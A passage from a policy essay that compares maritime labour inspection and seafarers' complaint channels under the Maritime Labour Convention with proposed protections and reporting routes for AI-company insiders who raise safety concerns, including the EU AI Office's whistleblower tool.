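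The Tokyo group makes a bolder claim on weaker evidence. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, a falling casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate prove that the group has helped to eliminate bad ships. But both rates would also fall if ships improved for reasons unrelated to inspection.

On this evidence, port inspection probably makes ships safer. There is much less evidence about whether it gets crews paid, and none of this research measured whether seafarers who complained kept their jobs.

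### Australia's bans

A port state can also keep a ship out. AMSA banned no ships in 2025, but it banned at least four in 2026.

| Ship | Inspection | What inspectors found | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ocean Bright* | March | Eight crew members owed US$46,334 | 180 days |
| *BBG Wuzhou* | April | Almost seven months without pay, A$68,994 owed, too little food and no free drinking water | 180 days |
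| *FPMC B Forever* | April | Underpayment of almost A$15,000 and charges for drinking water | 45 days |
| *Wooyang Venus* | October | Falsified records of work and rest | 90 days |

AMSA detained the *Ocean Bright* in Newcastle after receiving a complaint that the crew had not been paid for two months (AMSA 2026). It ordered the ship to leave and banned it for six months only after the operator had corrected the breaches. The detention gave the operator a reason to pay the crew at once, and the ban punished it afterwards.

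AMSA had already warned the operator of *FPMC B Forever*, Formosa Plastics Marine Corporation, by putting it on a list of poor performers in November 2025. This made all the company's ships eligible for inspection every three months instead of every six. Five months later inspectors found the underpayment. "Underpaying seafarers – by any amount – is unlawful", said an AMSA director in the announcement of the ban (AMSA, 2026). The ban's published end date moved earlier twice. Baird Maritime's *Australian authorities issue ban on Liberian-flagged bulker for labour violations* (2026) notes that AMSA corrected it from 4 October to 28 July. AMSA's *Refusal of access list and letters of warning list* later gave 13 June, without explaining the change.

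Bans can cost operators millions in lost revenue, according to gCaptain (2026), a shipping news site. Nobody has published a calculation, but even a much lower figure would far exceed the wages at stake. Suppose a ban costs A$1 million. An operator who withholds A$69,000 in wages keeps the money if nobody notices, but must pay it and loses the A$1 million if AMSA finds out. Withholding the wages becomes unprofitable once the chance of a ban exceeds about 6 per cent. A fine equal to the unpaid wages would deter the operator only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 50 per cent.

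Nobody knows how likely an operator that underpays its crew is to be caught, because the number that escape is unknown. An operator with a large fleet can also send a different ship to Australia, since a ban normally applies to one vessel, though AMSA can extend the ban to the company's other ships if the whole company has a bad record.

### Where inspection fails

Many ships spend only a day or two in port, while the crew is busy with cargo and supplies. An inspector has time to test a lifeboat but will find it harder to win the trust of a tired sailor who will be back at sea with the same officers by evening.

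Records of rest are especially easy to falsify. The Convention generally entitles seafarers to at least ten hours' rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days, and the crew must keep a record. The World Maritime University's *A Culture of Adjustment* (2020) found that seafarers routinely alter these records to show compliance, often because the ship has too few people for the work. Officers who recorded the true hours would create evidence against their own ship. Inspectors can detect false entries only by comparing the records with other evidence, such as the times when the ship was loading or taking a pilot aboard.

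Schuler (2026), in *Australia Bans Bulk Carrier Over Repeated Falsification of Crew Rest Records*, describes the events that led to the ban on the *Wooyang Venus*. In December 2023, inspectors answering a complaint from the ITF found falsified hours, bad food and evidence that the master had assaulted a seafarer. AMSA detained the ship, and the operator produced a plan that included better food and training on hours of rest. In August 2026 AMSA detained the ship again because the crew were not recording their hours properly. In October, after another complaint, inspectors found that someone had falsified the records to hide excessive hours, and AMSA detained the ship a third time and banned it. So an operator can promise to improve, get its ship back and go on breaking the same rule for almost three years. Complaints led to the first and third detentions.

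Standards may also differ between ports, though this is hard to measure. Ships under Panama's flag had almost the same detention rate in 2025 in the Paris region (5.4 per cent) and Australia (5.6 per cent). But the rate for ships under Singapore's flag was 1.6 per cent in the Paris region and 5 per cent in Australia. Australian inspectors could be stricter, or the Singapore-flagged ships that call there could be in worse condition. The type of ship explains some of the difference. Most ships that Australia inspects are bulk carriers, which inspectors in the Paris region detain more than twice as often as container ships. EMSA warns that very different approaches to compliance could undermine the Convention's aim of fair competition.

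An operator can also avoid strict ports. A ship banned from Australia can carry cargo between other countries until the ban ends. The Paris MoU is worried about ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at any port, so its inspectors never see them. These ships are probably among the worst.

### A condition for selling AI

A state where AI is sold could bar companies from selling advanced AI models there if they punish people, in any country, for telling the authorities about serious risks from those companies' models. A European rule of this kind would make a company's treatment of a tester in San Francisco a condition of selling in Europe, without making the tester a European employee.

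Australia has tried something similar with foreign cruise ships, which need a ministerial exemption from the coastal shipping law to sail between Australian ports. In early October 2026 the minister renewed the exemption with new conditions. According to the Maritime Union of Australia's *Cruise ship sector on notice to deliver basic legal protections* (2026), operators must now show that they don't interfere with crew members' right to organise, or to complain about safety or human rights abuses without fear of retribution. The condition applies to how a company treats its crew, whatever flag the ship flies. But it is too new to have produced results, and the union, which wants Australians to have the jobs, expects mistreatment to continue.

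### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Union is the market state best placed to try this, because its AI Act already covers any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer must normally appoint an EU representative before selling such a model there. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

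The AI Office can demand a developer's technical documents and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or for the source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk, and it can restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties, withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

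These powers concern the model and have little to do with staff. Suppose the London researcher reports a dangerous model to the AI Office and is then dismissed. The AI Office can investigate the danger, which most recipients of such a report could not do, but the Act gives it no clear power to penalise the dismissal. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive wouldn't help either, because the researcher's employment doesn't come under EU law.

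Several large developers promised in the EU's Code of Practice not to retaliate, which adds a little pressure. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that broke the promise might find it harder to rely on the Code, and the AI Office could reasonably ask it to explain. But it isn't clear that retaliation alone would breach the Act, and a dismissed employee shouldn't count on that.

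The EU could close this gap with an amendment that barred every developer selling advanced models in the EU from retaliating against insiders who report safety concerns, enforced by the existing fines. The amendment should apply equally to European developers. Otherwise it would become a trade barrier and exclude only European insiders from its protection.

### What an inspector of AI companies would check

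Seafarers' complaints can often be checked by counting hours or dollars, but a retaliation claim depends on a manager's motive, which is hard to establish, as the disputed dismissals at OpenAI show. A regulator that had to decide every such dismissal worldwide would soon have far more cases than it could handle, and in many of them both the company and the employee would have reasonable arguments.

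The regulator could start by requiring a developer to hand over every standard employment, severance and confidentiality agreement it uses worldwide, including those of its subsidiaries. A lawyer could read most of them in a week. This check would have exposed OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism years before the press did, without requiring any departing employee to risk their shares. The *Wooyang Venus* case shows why the regulator should not simply trust the company's own papers, but compare them with agreements obtained directly from a sample of former staff.

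For dismissals, the regulator could instead investigate after a complaint, or when people who reported risks left a company unusually often. Its main advantage over a journalist would be access to the personnel records needed to compare a dismissal such as Jasmine Wang's with how the company treated similar conduct by others. Privacy law would limit what it could see and publish, but anonymised records would be enough for the comparison.

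Under the Convention, a ship's change of flag can trigger a fuller inspection, and the rule should also have an equivalent. If a developer moved its safety testers to a new subsidiary or replaced them with contractors soon after a damaging report, the regulator could have reasonable grounds for a fuller investigation. It would not have to prove that the company meant to avoid the law, because an investigation is not a penalty.

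A market regulator would have some advantages over a port inspector. It would have more time, because a developer that wants European customers has to stay in the market all year, whereas an inspector has to finish before the ship sails. The EU also has one main enforcer for general-purpose models instead of 27 national ones, which makes uneven standards less of a problem.

### A model does not dock

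A port state can hold the ship itself, but nothing comparable arrives when a European opens a chatbot that runs on computers in Texas. Detention works because it costs the owner money, though, and a market state can also cost a developer money. Large developers have European offices, business customers, and income that passes through European banks, so the AI Office can make them pay a fine without seizing a model.

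This answer is convincing for a company with a large European business, but much less so for one with none. If a developer in a country hostile to the EU publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it may have no European revenue to lose, and no official can recall the copies. The rule also gives a market state little power over a model a company uses only internally. An insider may discover the worst danger at that stage, months before the company sells the model. The company would still have reason to behave well if it sold older models in the EU and the rule covered reports about all its models, not just those on sale.

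A developer could also keep a new model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024. That would be an odd response to a rule against retaliation, because an honest company could comply with little difficulty, and to escape the rule it would have to keep all its other models out too. A developer is more likely to do this if the rule adds to many other grievances about European regulation.

### Harm to users

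When AMSA bans a bulk carrier, another ship can carry the coal. Withdrawing a widely used model could interrupt work at hospitals, schools and thousands of businesses that had no part in mistreating anyone. Some customers might switch to a less safe model. The company would know this, so it might not believe the threat of a ban.

For that reason withdrawal should not be the normal penalty. A fine leaves the service running. A regulator could also ban the company from signing up new business customers, or from releasing its next model until it had dealt with the reprisal. A hold on the next model resembles Australia's practice of refusing a ship future entry, which leaves its present cargo intact. The hold would need new legislation, because the AI Act doesn't require a developer to get approval before each release. Europeans would wait longer for better models, but nobody would lose a service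 they already relied on.

The size of the fine also matters. A company that expects to avoid delaying a product worth billions by silencing a warning may regard a fine of a few million euros as a business expense. The wage bans deter because losing access costs the operator far more than it saved on wages. A ceiling of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is probably high enough to deter AI companies, if the Commission is willing to impose fines close to it.

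### Foreign employment contracts

An Australian inspector can hold a ship until a Greek company pays its Filipino engineer, even though the inspector can't rewrite the engineer's contract. The company can comply without anyone deciding which country's courts should hear the wage claim. Similarly, the European AI Office can't reinstate a tester in San Francisco, whose contract is a matter for American law, but it could accept a settlement with the tester as a reason to reduce a fine.

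States already restrict trade because of how companies treat workers abroad. The United States has banned imports of goods made with forced labour since 1930, and the EU adopted its own ban on such products in 2024. These laws cover goods rather than services, and forced labour is a much graver wrong than unfair dismissal. They therefore show only that a state may consider foreign working conditions when regulating its market, not that every requirement it might set for selling there would be acceptable.

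The comparison with ports is weakest on legitimacy. An Australian inspector applies a standard that 112 states have ratified and that shipowners helped to negotiate, whereas the EU would apply its own standard to American and Chinese companies. Their governments could retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A developer might also face contradictory orders, for example if China treated a report to Brussels as the disclosure of a state secret. The EU could reduce these conflicts by protecting insiders' reports to their own country's authorities as well as to EU authorities, and by not penalising a company for obeying a specific legal order at home. Exempting companies under such orders would leave some Chinese insiders with little protection, but the EU probably can't give them much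 anyway.

The rule would still be worth adopting as a supplement to employment law. It could do the most good with contracts that silence people, because these are easy to check and a company can correct them everywhere at once. For a tester who has just lost a job in San Francisco, it would be slower and less certain than a good Californian law. But SB 53 doesn't protect that tester for warning the AI Office, and a European rule could make the developer pay for the dismissal.

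## Complaint channels at sea and for AI insiders

Port inspectors can check only what they know to look for, and they often learn what to look for from complaints, as they did on the *Wooyang Venus* and the *Seacon Yokohama*. Crews are more likely to complain if they think somebody will act and the master won't find out who spoke. In a well-run port, the MLC's complaint system often gets a response, but it can't always hide the complainant. Official channels for AI insiders began to open in late 2025. They also have difficulty hiding the complainant, and they face problems that are rare in shipping, such as evidence that is too dangerous to send by email.

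### One engineer's complaint

Suppose the engineer from Manila has been working 14-hour days and receiving only part of the agreed pay. The Convention (*MLC 2006, as amended*) requires flag states to ensure that their ships have a procedure for handling complaints about such treatment fairly and quickly. Everyone on board must receive a copy of the procedure, with contact details for the authorities in the flag state and in the seafarer's country of residence, and the name of someone on the ship who can offer impartial advice in confidence.

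Under the ILO's guidelines, which states must consider but needn't follow exactly, the engineer would first complain to the head of department, here the chief engineer. If that fails, the complaint goes to the master and then to the shipowner in Greece. Complaints are recorded in writing, and the engineer gets a copy and may bring another seafarer for support. The engineer can also go straight to the master or to an outside authority, which matters because the chief engineer may have ordered the 14-hour days.

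*MSN 1849 (M) Amendment 1 Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2026) sets out the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's rules for British ships. The agency accepts that a small crew may have nobody who can give impartial advice, and says it will consider other arrangements. It also says that people who work on a ship but are employed by the shipowner's customer should have copies of both companies' complaint procedures. An outside evaluator who tests a model at a developer's office is in a similar position and would benefit from the same rule.

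When the ship reaches Newcastle, the engineer can complain to an AMSA inspector in person or online. AMSA's *Maritime Labour Convention guidance* recommends trying the on-board procedure first but doesn't require it. The inspector must make an initial investigation and, where appropriate, try to settle the matter on the ship. If the problem affects the whole crew, the inspector should consider a fuller inspection. If it affects only the engineer, and the engineer hasn't yet used the on-board procedure, the inspector should suggest using it unless there is a good reason not to.

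Fear of reprisal counts as a good reason for not using the on-board complaint procedure. But according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 487 (M) Amendment 2 MLC, 2006 On-shore complaints* (2022), a British inspector does not have to do anything more once a seafarer has agreed to go back and use it. A seafarer who is too afraid to mention that fear could therefore end up complaining to the officer they hoped to avoid.

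If the breach is serious enough, AMSA detains the ship. If it isn't, and nobody can settle the complaint on board, AMSA must notify Panama, the flag state, and ask for a plan to correct the problem by a deadline. The inspector may then leave the case to Panama if Panama has an acceptable plan and effective procedures for carrying it out.

If Panama doesn't resolve the complaint, AMSA sends the inspector's report to the Director-General of the ILO in Geneva, with any reply from Panama, and informs the shipowners' and seafarers' organisations in Australia. The ILO can't order the Greek company to pay. It records the case and alerts people who might use it in other proceedings. By then the ship has probably left, so the engineer's best chance of getting paid is while it is still in Newcastle.

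### Who learns the engineer's name

| Stage | Who is likely to learn the name | Protection under the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser on board | The adviser | Advice in confidence |
| Head of department and master | Both, and anyone who reads the written record | Safeguards against victimisation, but no secrecy |
| Shipowner | Managers ashore | The same |
| Port inspector | The inspector | "Appropriate steps" to keep the complaint confidential |
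| Flag state | Its officials, if the port state passes the name on | Its inspectors must keep the source secret and not reveal that a complaint prompted an inspection |
| ILO and national organisations | Nobody, if the port state removes the name | "Appropriate steps" by the port state |

The Convention sets stricter confidentiality rules for flag-state inspectors than for port inspectors, although frightened crews may have more use for port inspectors. AMSA partly closes this gap in its *Complaints resolution*, where it undertakes not to give the shipowner or master any indication of who complained and, "where possible", not to reveal that a complaint led to the inspection.

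Inspectors can't always keep a complainant's identity confidential. The ILO's guidelines entitle the master and shipowner to give their account. An inspector can examine the whole crew's hours without explaining why, but can hardly ask about one engineer's missing wages without identifying the engineer. Even a general question may identify the complainant on a ship with only three or four engineers. When AMSA refers a complaint to a flag state or another port, it can no longer control who learns the complainant's name. It expects the authorities there to protect the seafarer but can't force them to.

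### Union inspectors, chaplains and CHIRP

The engineer can avoid some of these risks by letting someone else complain. Under the Convention's rules for port inspections, unions, associations and "any person with an interest in the safety of the ship" can complain. An inspector from the ITF, the global union body, could complain in the union's name without telling AMSA who supplied the information. ITF inspectors can't detain a ship, but they know what a proper contract and payslip look like and whom to call. The ITF and the Maritime Union of Australia made 22 complaints to AMSA in 2025, down from 54 in 2021.

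Union inspectors can also help people who have already lost their jobs for complaining. CHIRP's *Annual Digest of Reports and Insight Articles* (2026) describes the crew of a 24-metre vessel who repeatedly complained about mould, a spider infestation and poor safety. The fire extinguishers were out of date or didn't work, and there were no life jackets inside. The captain dismissed several of the crew without notice or a way home. Because the captain also owned the vessel, they had nobody higher to turn to within the business. They got help only after an ITF inspector intervened.

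Port chaplains see far more ships than government inspectors do. The Mission to Seafarers, a Christian charity, reported visiting 6,065 ships in Australia in 2025, more than twice the number of initial inspections AMSA carried out. It also gave lifts to more than 90,000 seafarers. A sailor who accepts a lift to the shops doesn't look like someone making a complaint, so a chaplain may hear things that an inspector in uniform wouldn't.

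In July 2025 the Mission complained to AMSA about the *Navios Ray*, passing on the crew's concerns about overwork, too little rest, missing wage documents, difficulty getting cash advances and having to buy their own drinking water. AMSA found that the ship didn't regularly offer cash advances and that the master had exerted undue influence over the crew. It recorded these as deficiencies and closed the complaint once the ship had corrected them. A crew under that pressure would have had little reason to trust a complaint procedure that led to the master.

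CHIRP, a British charity that runs a confidential reporting programme, received 330 maritime reports in 2025. It refuses anonymous reports because it can't validate them, but it keeps reporters' names secret, even when it contacts the company or the flag state. Once it has enough information, it deletes the identifying details from its database, and from all backups within 63 days. After that, CHIRP can't contact the reporter, and nobody can get the name from its files. It publishes some of the cases, without names, so other crews can learn from them.

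CHIRP reports that corrective action followed in "virtually every instance" in 2025, but some of it was poor. One crew reported cockroaches in their food and bedding and a captain who threatened them to keep them quiet. Port inspectors had missed the problem twice. CHIRP contacted the flag state, which contacted the company, which arranged to fumigate the ship. Some of the crew were reportedly asleep in their cabins when it began, and they later had to carry out a second round without proper masks. CHIRP took the case back to the flag state. CHIRP can embarrass a company or alert a government, but it has no inspectors to send aboard.

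### What complaints reveal in Australia

AMSA received 169 complaints in 2025, although its breakdown by source adds up to only 167. Seafarers made 102 directly, and welfare groups made 13. AMSA thinks the large number of direct complaints shows that seafarers know their rights better and are more willing to come forward. But seafarers also made about 61 per cent of complaints in 2021, so the figures don't show any recent improvement.

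AMSA resolved 28.4 per cent of the complaints and issued deficiencies in response to another 19.5 per cent. It referred 20.1 per cent to flag states and 8.3 per cent to the Fair Work Ombudsman, Australia's workplace regulator. It classed the remaining 23.7 per cent as unsubstantiated, which may include true complaints that inspectors couldn't prove as well as false ones. AMSA doesn't report what flag states did with the complaints it referred to them, so the system's overall success rate is unknown.

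Crews complain about different things from those that inspectors find.

| Subject | Concerns in complaints | Deficiencies on foreign ships |
|---|---|---|
| Employment conditions, such as pay, hours and contracts | 167 (58%) | 105 (9%) |
| Accommodation, food and recreation | 57 (20%) | 342 (29%) |
| Health, safety, medical care and welfare | 63 (22%) | 724 (61%) |
| Other | 2 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
| Total | 289 | 1,185 |

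AMSA concludes, probably rightly, that complaints reveal problems, such as underpayment, that inspectors can't readily observe. An inspector can see a filthy galley but not how much money reaches a seafarer's bank account, and the seafarer may be the only person who knows how long they really worked. On the *Seacon Yokohama*, the company's records looked correct, so without a complaint an inspector would have had little reason to ask for private bank statements. Once AMSA was investigating, it also found that crew members had been fined in breach of their collective agreement. The seafarer who had complained was pleased with the result.

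However, the table exaggerates the contrast. It compares crews' allegations with inspectors' findings, and some of the allegations about pay may have been wrong or impossible to prove. An inspector may record six safety faults on one ship but count the underpayment of 20 sailors as a single deficiency. The deficiencies also include some that inspectors found because of a complaint.

Complaints seem to help inspectors find the worst ships. AMSA detained five ships for labour breaches after investigating complaints, or about three for every 100 complaints. Over the whole year, it detained 12 foreign ships for labour breaches in 2,769 initial inspections (one more than its inspections report counts), or about 0.4 for every 100 inspections.

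This doesn't mean that a complaint makes an inspector seven times as effective. The five ships are probably also counted among the 12. Seafarers also tend to complain about bad ships, and an inspector who visited them without knowing about the complaints might have detained some anyway. But an authority with few inspectors gains a lot just from learning which ships to visit. If all five are among the 12, complaints led to about 40 per cent of the labour detentions.

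Similarly, a regulator of AI companies could read a developer's safety report and still not know that managers had cut the testing short or left out the worst result. The people who ran the tests might be the only ones who knew.

### Few seafarers use the procedure on board

According to IHRB, a survey by the research body Seafarers' Rights International found that 80 per cent of respondents had an on-board complaint procedure but only 17 per cent had ever used it. IHRB does not give the survey's date or the number of respondents. The figures may come from research on the Convention's enforcement announced in Seafarers' Rights International's *MLC 65% effective says SRI* (2024). Without details of the sample, it is hard to know whether the respondents were typical, since people who answer a survey about their rights may know more about them, or have more to complain about, than other seafarers.

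The 80 per cent figure is worrying in itself, because the Convention requires a procedure on every ship it covers. Many of the remaining fifth were either on ships that broke this rule or didn't know a procedure existed. The 17 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because we don't know how many of the others had a grievance. Some may have had good employers, or a chief engineer who dealt with problems informally.

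Better evidence of silence comes from people who definitely had something to report. In the recruitment-fee survey, only one in five of those asked to pay told the authorities. According to IHRB's *Seafarers and Illegal Recruitment Fees* (2024), 2,627 seafarers answered the survey between May and July 2024. It covered recruitment, but there is similar evidence about conditions at sea. In a Global Maritime Forum pilot project, 42 per cent of the maritime workers surveyed had experienced bullying or harassment. Sailors' Society's *Unique Snapshot highlights true state of bullying and harassment* cites research by the charity Safer Waves, which found that victims and witnesses of sexual offences at sea rarely report them and that those who do seldom get a satisfactory outcome.

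Fear is only part of the reason seafarers don't report problems. IHRB also mentions fatigue and ignorance of the law. James Foong, a container-ship captain writing for CHIRP, adds dislike of paperwork and the belief that reporting won't change anything. According to Nautilus Federation's *Unrest at sea*, seafarers are often unsure who employs them, which makes it hard to know whom to complain about. In an older Seafarers' Rights International survey with 3,480 replies, nearly half said they would be reluctant to cooperate fully with accident investigators. Seatrade Maritime reports that some feared for their jobs, but others feared prosecution or distrusted the authorities.

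The Australian figures also suggest that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of good conditions. Complaints to AMSA fell from 279 in 2021 to 169 in 2025, while labour deficiencies rose from about 35 to 43 per 100 inspections. Much of the fall probably reflects the end of the pandemic, which had kept many crews from getting home, as concerns about repatriation dropped from 104 to 23. But there is no sign that life on board improved enough to explain the rest.

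Fear and low expectations therefore probably explain more of the low use of the on-board procedure than contentment does, though nobody knows how much each contributes. New amendments to the Convention will require confidential reporting of harassment, but IHRB expects them to take effect only in late December 2027.

An AI company that receives few hotline reports could find out why by commissioning an independent, anonymous survey of its staff. The survey would ask whether they had a serious safety concern in the past year and whether they told anyone.

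### The EU AI Office's tool

For an AI insider, the closest thing to an inspector in port is the EU AI Office, which opened its reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission, anyone with a professional connection to a developer within the AI Office's remit can use it. They may report anonymously and send documents in any EU language. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask further questions without learning who the reporter is, whereas CHIRP can no longer contact its reporters once it deletes their details.

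According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It reports back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. It also uses certified encryption and restricts which staff can see the reports.

These deadlines are reasonable for a complicated investigation but slow for a warning about a model due for release within days. When AMSA heard in September 2025 that the *HL Midland* had too little fresh food, it ordered the ship to fix the shortage before sailing. An AI company does not have to wait for an official in the same way before releasing a model. The AI Office is free to act faster, but an insider would be wise to mark an urgent report as urgent, and the AI Office should promise to read such reports within a day.

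AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff receive all reports and must get the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The consent requirement is a much clearer promise than the "appropriate steps" in the MLC. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, had some input into the channel's policies, so it isn't a fully independent judge. AIWI acknowledges that it can't verify how the protections work in practice.

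People outside the EU can use the tool too, so the tester in San Francisco can write to Brussels. EU law won't protect that tester from dismissal, so anonymity matters far more than it would for a colleague in Dublin. AIWI suggests that some Americans could gain protection from the SEC, the US financial regulator, through a separate procedure if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders. It advises getting a lawyer before contacting the AI Office.

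The AI Office can do more with a report from abroad than AMSA can. If a complaint is about a ship that isn't coming to Australia, AMSA can only refer the complaint and put an alert on the ship in case it returns. The AI Office can investigate any model on the European market, wherever the person who reported it works.

### New York and California

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Workers can report anonymously, and the invitation extends to anyone else with relevant inside knowledge. Her office can already act on fraud, privacy breaches and hacking. From 1 January 2027 it can also sue developers for breaking the RAISE Act, which requires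 them to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

The portal seems best suited to reports of broken laws. An attorney general's lawyers know how to investigate a company that has lied about its data security. They may find it harder to judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was good enough, and would need help from scientists.

In California, SB 53 lets the staff it protects report to the state's attorney general, and AIWI said in November 2025 that his office would introduce a channel for them. The law exempts their reports from public-records requests. The attorney general may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first seriously consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 2027 he must also publish anonymised information about the reports each year.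 Ideally, this will be as useful as AMSA's figures and will include how many reports led to action.

The law also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. An engineer outside the safety team could use this channel, but without SB 53's special protection.

A report to a state attorney general could reach the company it concerns, a risk that seafarers rarely face. An attorney general who sues a company may have to give it some of the evidence, and California is already suing OpenAI. A court might let the state withhold an informant's name, but the content of the report could still identify the person. Before giving a name, an insider should ask how the office would protect a report in a lawsuit. Both states would do well to adopt the AI Office's rule on consent.

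### Lawyers and support groups

Independent support groups are the nearest thing AI insiders have to union inspectors. AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free, even if the insiders want to remain anonymous, and can add technical expertise. But it can't enter a developer's office and ask to see test results, as an ITF inspector might ask to see payslips. The Commission has a separate tool for complaints about breaches of the AI Act, which might allow a group to raise a case without involving the insider directly. The group would still need evidence, most of which would have to come from the insider.

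A lawyer is usually a safer first contact than a technical adviser. British law protects what workers tell a lawyer in order to get legal advice, without the conditions it sets for reports to regulators. The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets also covers disclosures to lawyers, though only about suspected violations of law. Neither rule clearly covers disclosures to an AI researcher who offers an opinion. An insider should describe the problem to a researcher only in general terms until a lawyer advises otherwise.

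Contacting a support group can itself look suspicious, as OpenAI's reported interest in its dismissed researchers' private chats suggests. The MLC provides an inexpensive partial solution: every seafarer receives the authorities' contact details, so having them is not evidence of a complaint. AI developers could give everyone, including contractors and outside evaluators, a list of the authorities and legal advisers they may contact. One employee told AIWI that they wanted a channel where they could be sure that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate".

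### Trade secrets and small teams

A sailor can prove underpayment with their own bank statement, but an AI insider's evidence usually belongs to the employer and may include test results, code or plans for an unreleased model. Under the Convention, flag-state inspectors may not reveal commercial secrets they learn in their work, even after leaving the job, and face penalties if they do. Any authority that receives reports about AI should put its staff and outside experts under the same duty. The AI Act already obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets.

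This won't always protect the insider. The American immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials but doesn't list foreign ones, so the tester in San Francisco might not have it when sending documents to Brussels. A first report could avoid the problem by leaving the documents out. The insider could name the model, describe the danger in general terms and say which records to ask for, and the AI Office could then use its own powers to get them from the developer. Similarly, an inspector who hears about false wage records goes aboard and asks for the books.

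If only four people knew that a particular test existed, the AI Office's request for it could expose the insider. The Office could instead ask for all the tests from that month, and perhaps ask other developers for theirs as well. This takes more work, but it gives a suspicious manager far less evidence of who made the report.

### Export controls and dangerous details

Some technical information is illegal to send abroad without a licence. American export rules can treat showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and British rules cover electronic transfers. A general warning that a model can help with biological weapons is unlikely to break these rules, but a transcript in which the model explains how to make one might. The London researcher would also lose whistleblower protection by committing such an offence.

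Governments could issue a standing licence for reports to named foreign authorities, with conditions on how the authorities store them. Until they do, an insider should send a first report without technical details and give any controlled information to an authority in their own country, after taking legal advice. That authority could then arrange to transfer the information lawfully to its counterparts in Brussels or Sacramento.

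Even a legal transfer could be dangerous. A file that shows how to get past a model's safeguards would be valuable to criminals, and encryption doesn't protect it if it's stolen after an official has opened it. The reporting form should therefore tell people not to upload working instructions for weapons or cyberattacks. If investigators need to see them, a few security-cleared specialists could examine them on a secure computer or at the developer's premises, and the system should log everyone who opens the file.

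CHIRP's practice of deleting names quickly would be a poor model for such cases. An insider who later loses their job may need the authority to confirm that they made a report and when. The authority would do better to delete the dangerous material once the specialists have finished with it and keep the insider's name, if they gave one, in a separate file that very few people can open.

### Reporting without a settled standard

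The engineer from Manila can compare 14-hour working days with the Convention's minimum of ten hours' rest in 24, but the London researcher has no such number. Experts disagree about how much help with a weapon makes a model too dangerous to release, and companies set different limits for themselves. An honest insider may therefore report something that turns out to be acceptable, and an official may dismiss a real danger because it breaks no clear rule.

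The AI Office has made a good start by also welcoming reports about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. New York's and California's attorneys general should do the same, even if they can't always act on what they learn. The form could ask what the insider observed, what harm they fear, how likely they think it is, and whether the company has departed from its own published safety framework. The last of these is often the easiest to check.

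Recipients should also expect not to be able to confirm many reports. AMSA classed almost a quarter of its complaints as unsubstantiated, even though it had detailed rules to apply on matters such as pay and rest. The share could easily be higher for AI, and that alone would not be evidence of bad faith. Officials should distinguish between reports they have disproved and reports they couldn't settle, and they should reopen an unsettled report if another insider later describes the same danger.

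The AI Office could develop clearer standards over time by publishing cases, as CHIRP does. Each would be a short account of a report and how the Office judged it, without naming the company or the insider or giving dangerous details. Because there are so few frontier developers, the Office might have to wait a year or combine similar cases to keep readers from guessing which company was involved. A tester who was unsure whether a result was worth reporting could then see how the Office had judged similar ones.

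## Reprisals at sea and remedies for AI insiders

Suppose the master of the Panama-flagged ship works out that the engineer from Manila complained in Newcastle. The master doesn't have to dismiss the engineer, whose job will end soon anyway because seafarers usually work on contracts of less than a year and go home between ships. The Greek company can tell the agency in Manila that it would prefer somebody else next time, or the agency can make that decision itself. The engineer is then not hired again, and has no dismissal letter to show a court and no way of knowing whether the complaint was the cause.

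Some seafarers say that people who refuse to pay illegal recruitment fees are denied work. IHRB's *Seafarers and Illegal Recruitment Fees 2024 Insights* (2024) quotes a deck cadet from Pakistan who had spent 18 months without a ship and blamed this on refusing to pay. An agency could also punish a complaint by withholding work.

Most AI staff have open-ended jobs, so an employer usually has to do something visible to get rid of one. Contractors and outside evaluators are closer to the engineer's position, because a developer can choose not to ask them to test the next model.

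### Two bans and two governments

The MLC bans both kinds of reprisal but makes different governments responsible for each. Flag states must "prohibit and penalize any kind of victimization" of a seafarer for complaining. The ILO text defines victimization as any adverse action by any person, unless the complaint was manifestly vexatious or malicious, so a seafarer who makes an honest mistake is still protected. States where private recruitment agencies operate must forbid them to use "means, mechanisms or lists" intended to keep seafarers out of work they are qualified for.

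In the engineer's case, Panama would have to enforce the first ban and the Philippines the second. Panama can penalise the shipowner, but it can't easily investigate an agency in Manila. The Philippines can inspect the agency and withdraw its licence, but its ban covers recruiters, not the Greek company. If that company keeps its own list and asks for other people by name, a Philippine inspector may find nothing. Australia, which received the complaint, must try to keep it confidential, but the Convention doesn't require it to find out whether the engineer ever worked again.

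The word "intended" also makes the ban on lists hard to enforce. An agency that writes "do not rehire" beside a name can say it was recording poor work. Two less prominent rules may be more useful. The record of employment that seafarers take from a ship must not comment on the quality of their work, so a master can't put a warning there. Agencies must also keep a register of everyone they place and let officials inspect it. Officials could use it to check whether seafarers who complained got fewer jobs than colleagues of the same rank. No labour-supply state appears to have published such a comparison.

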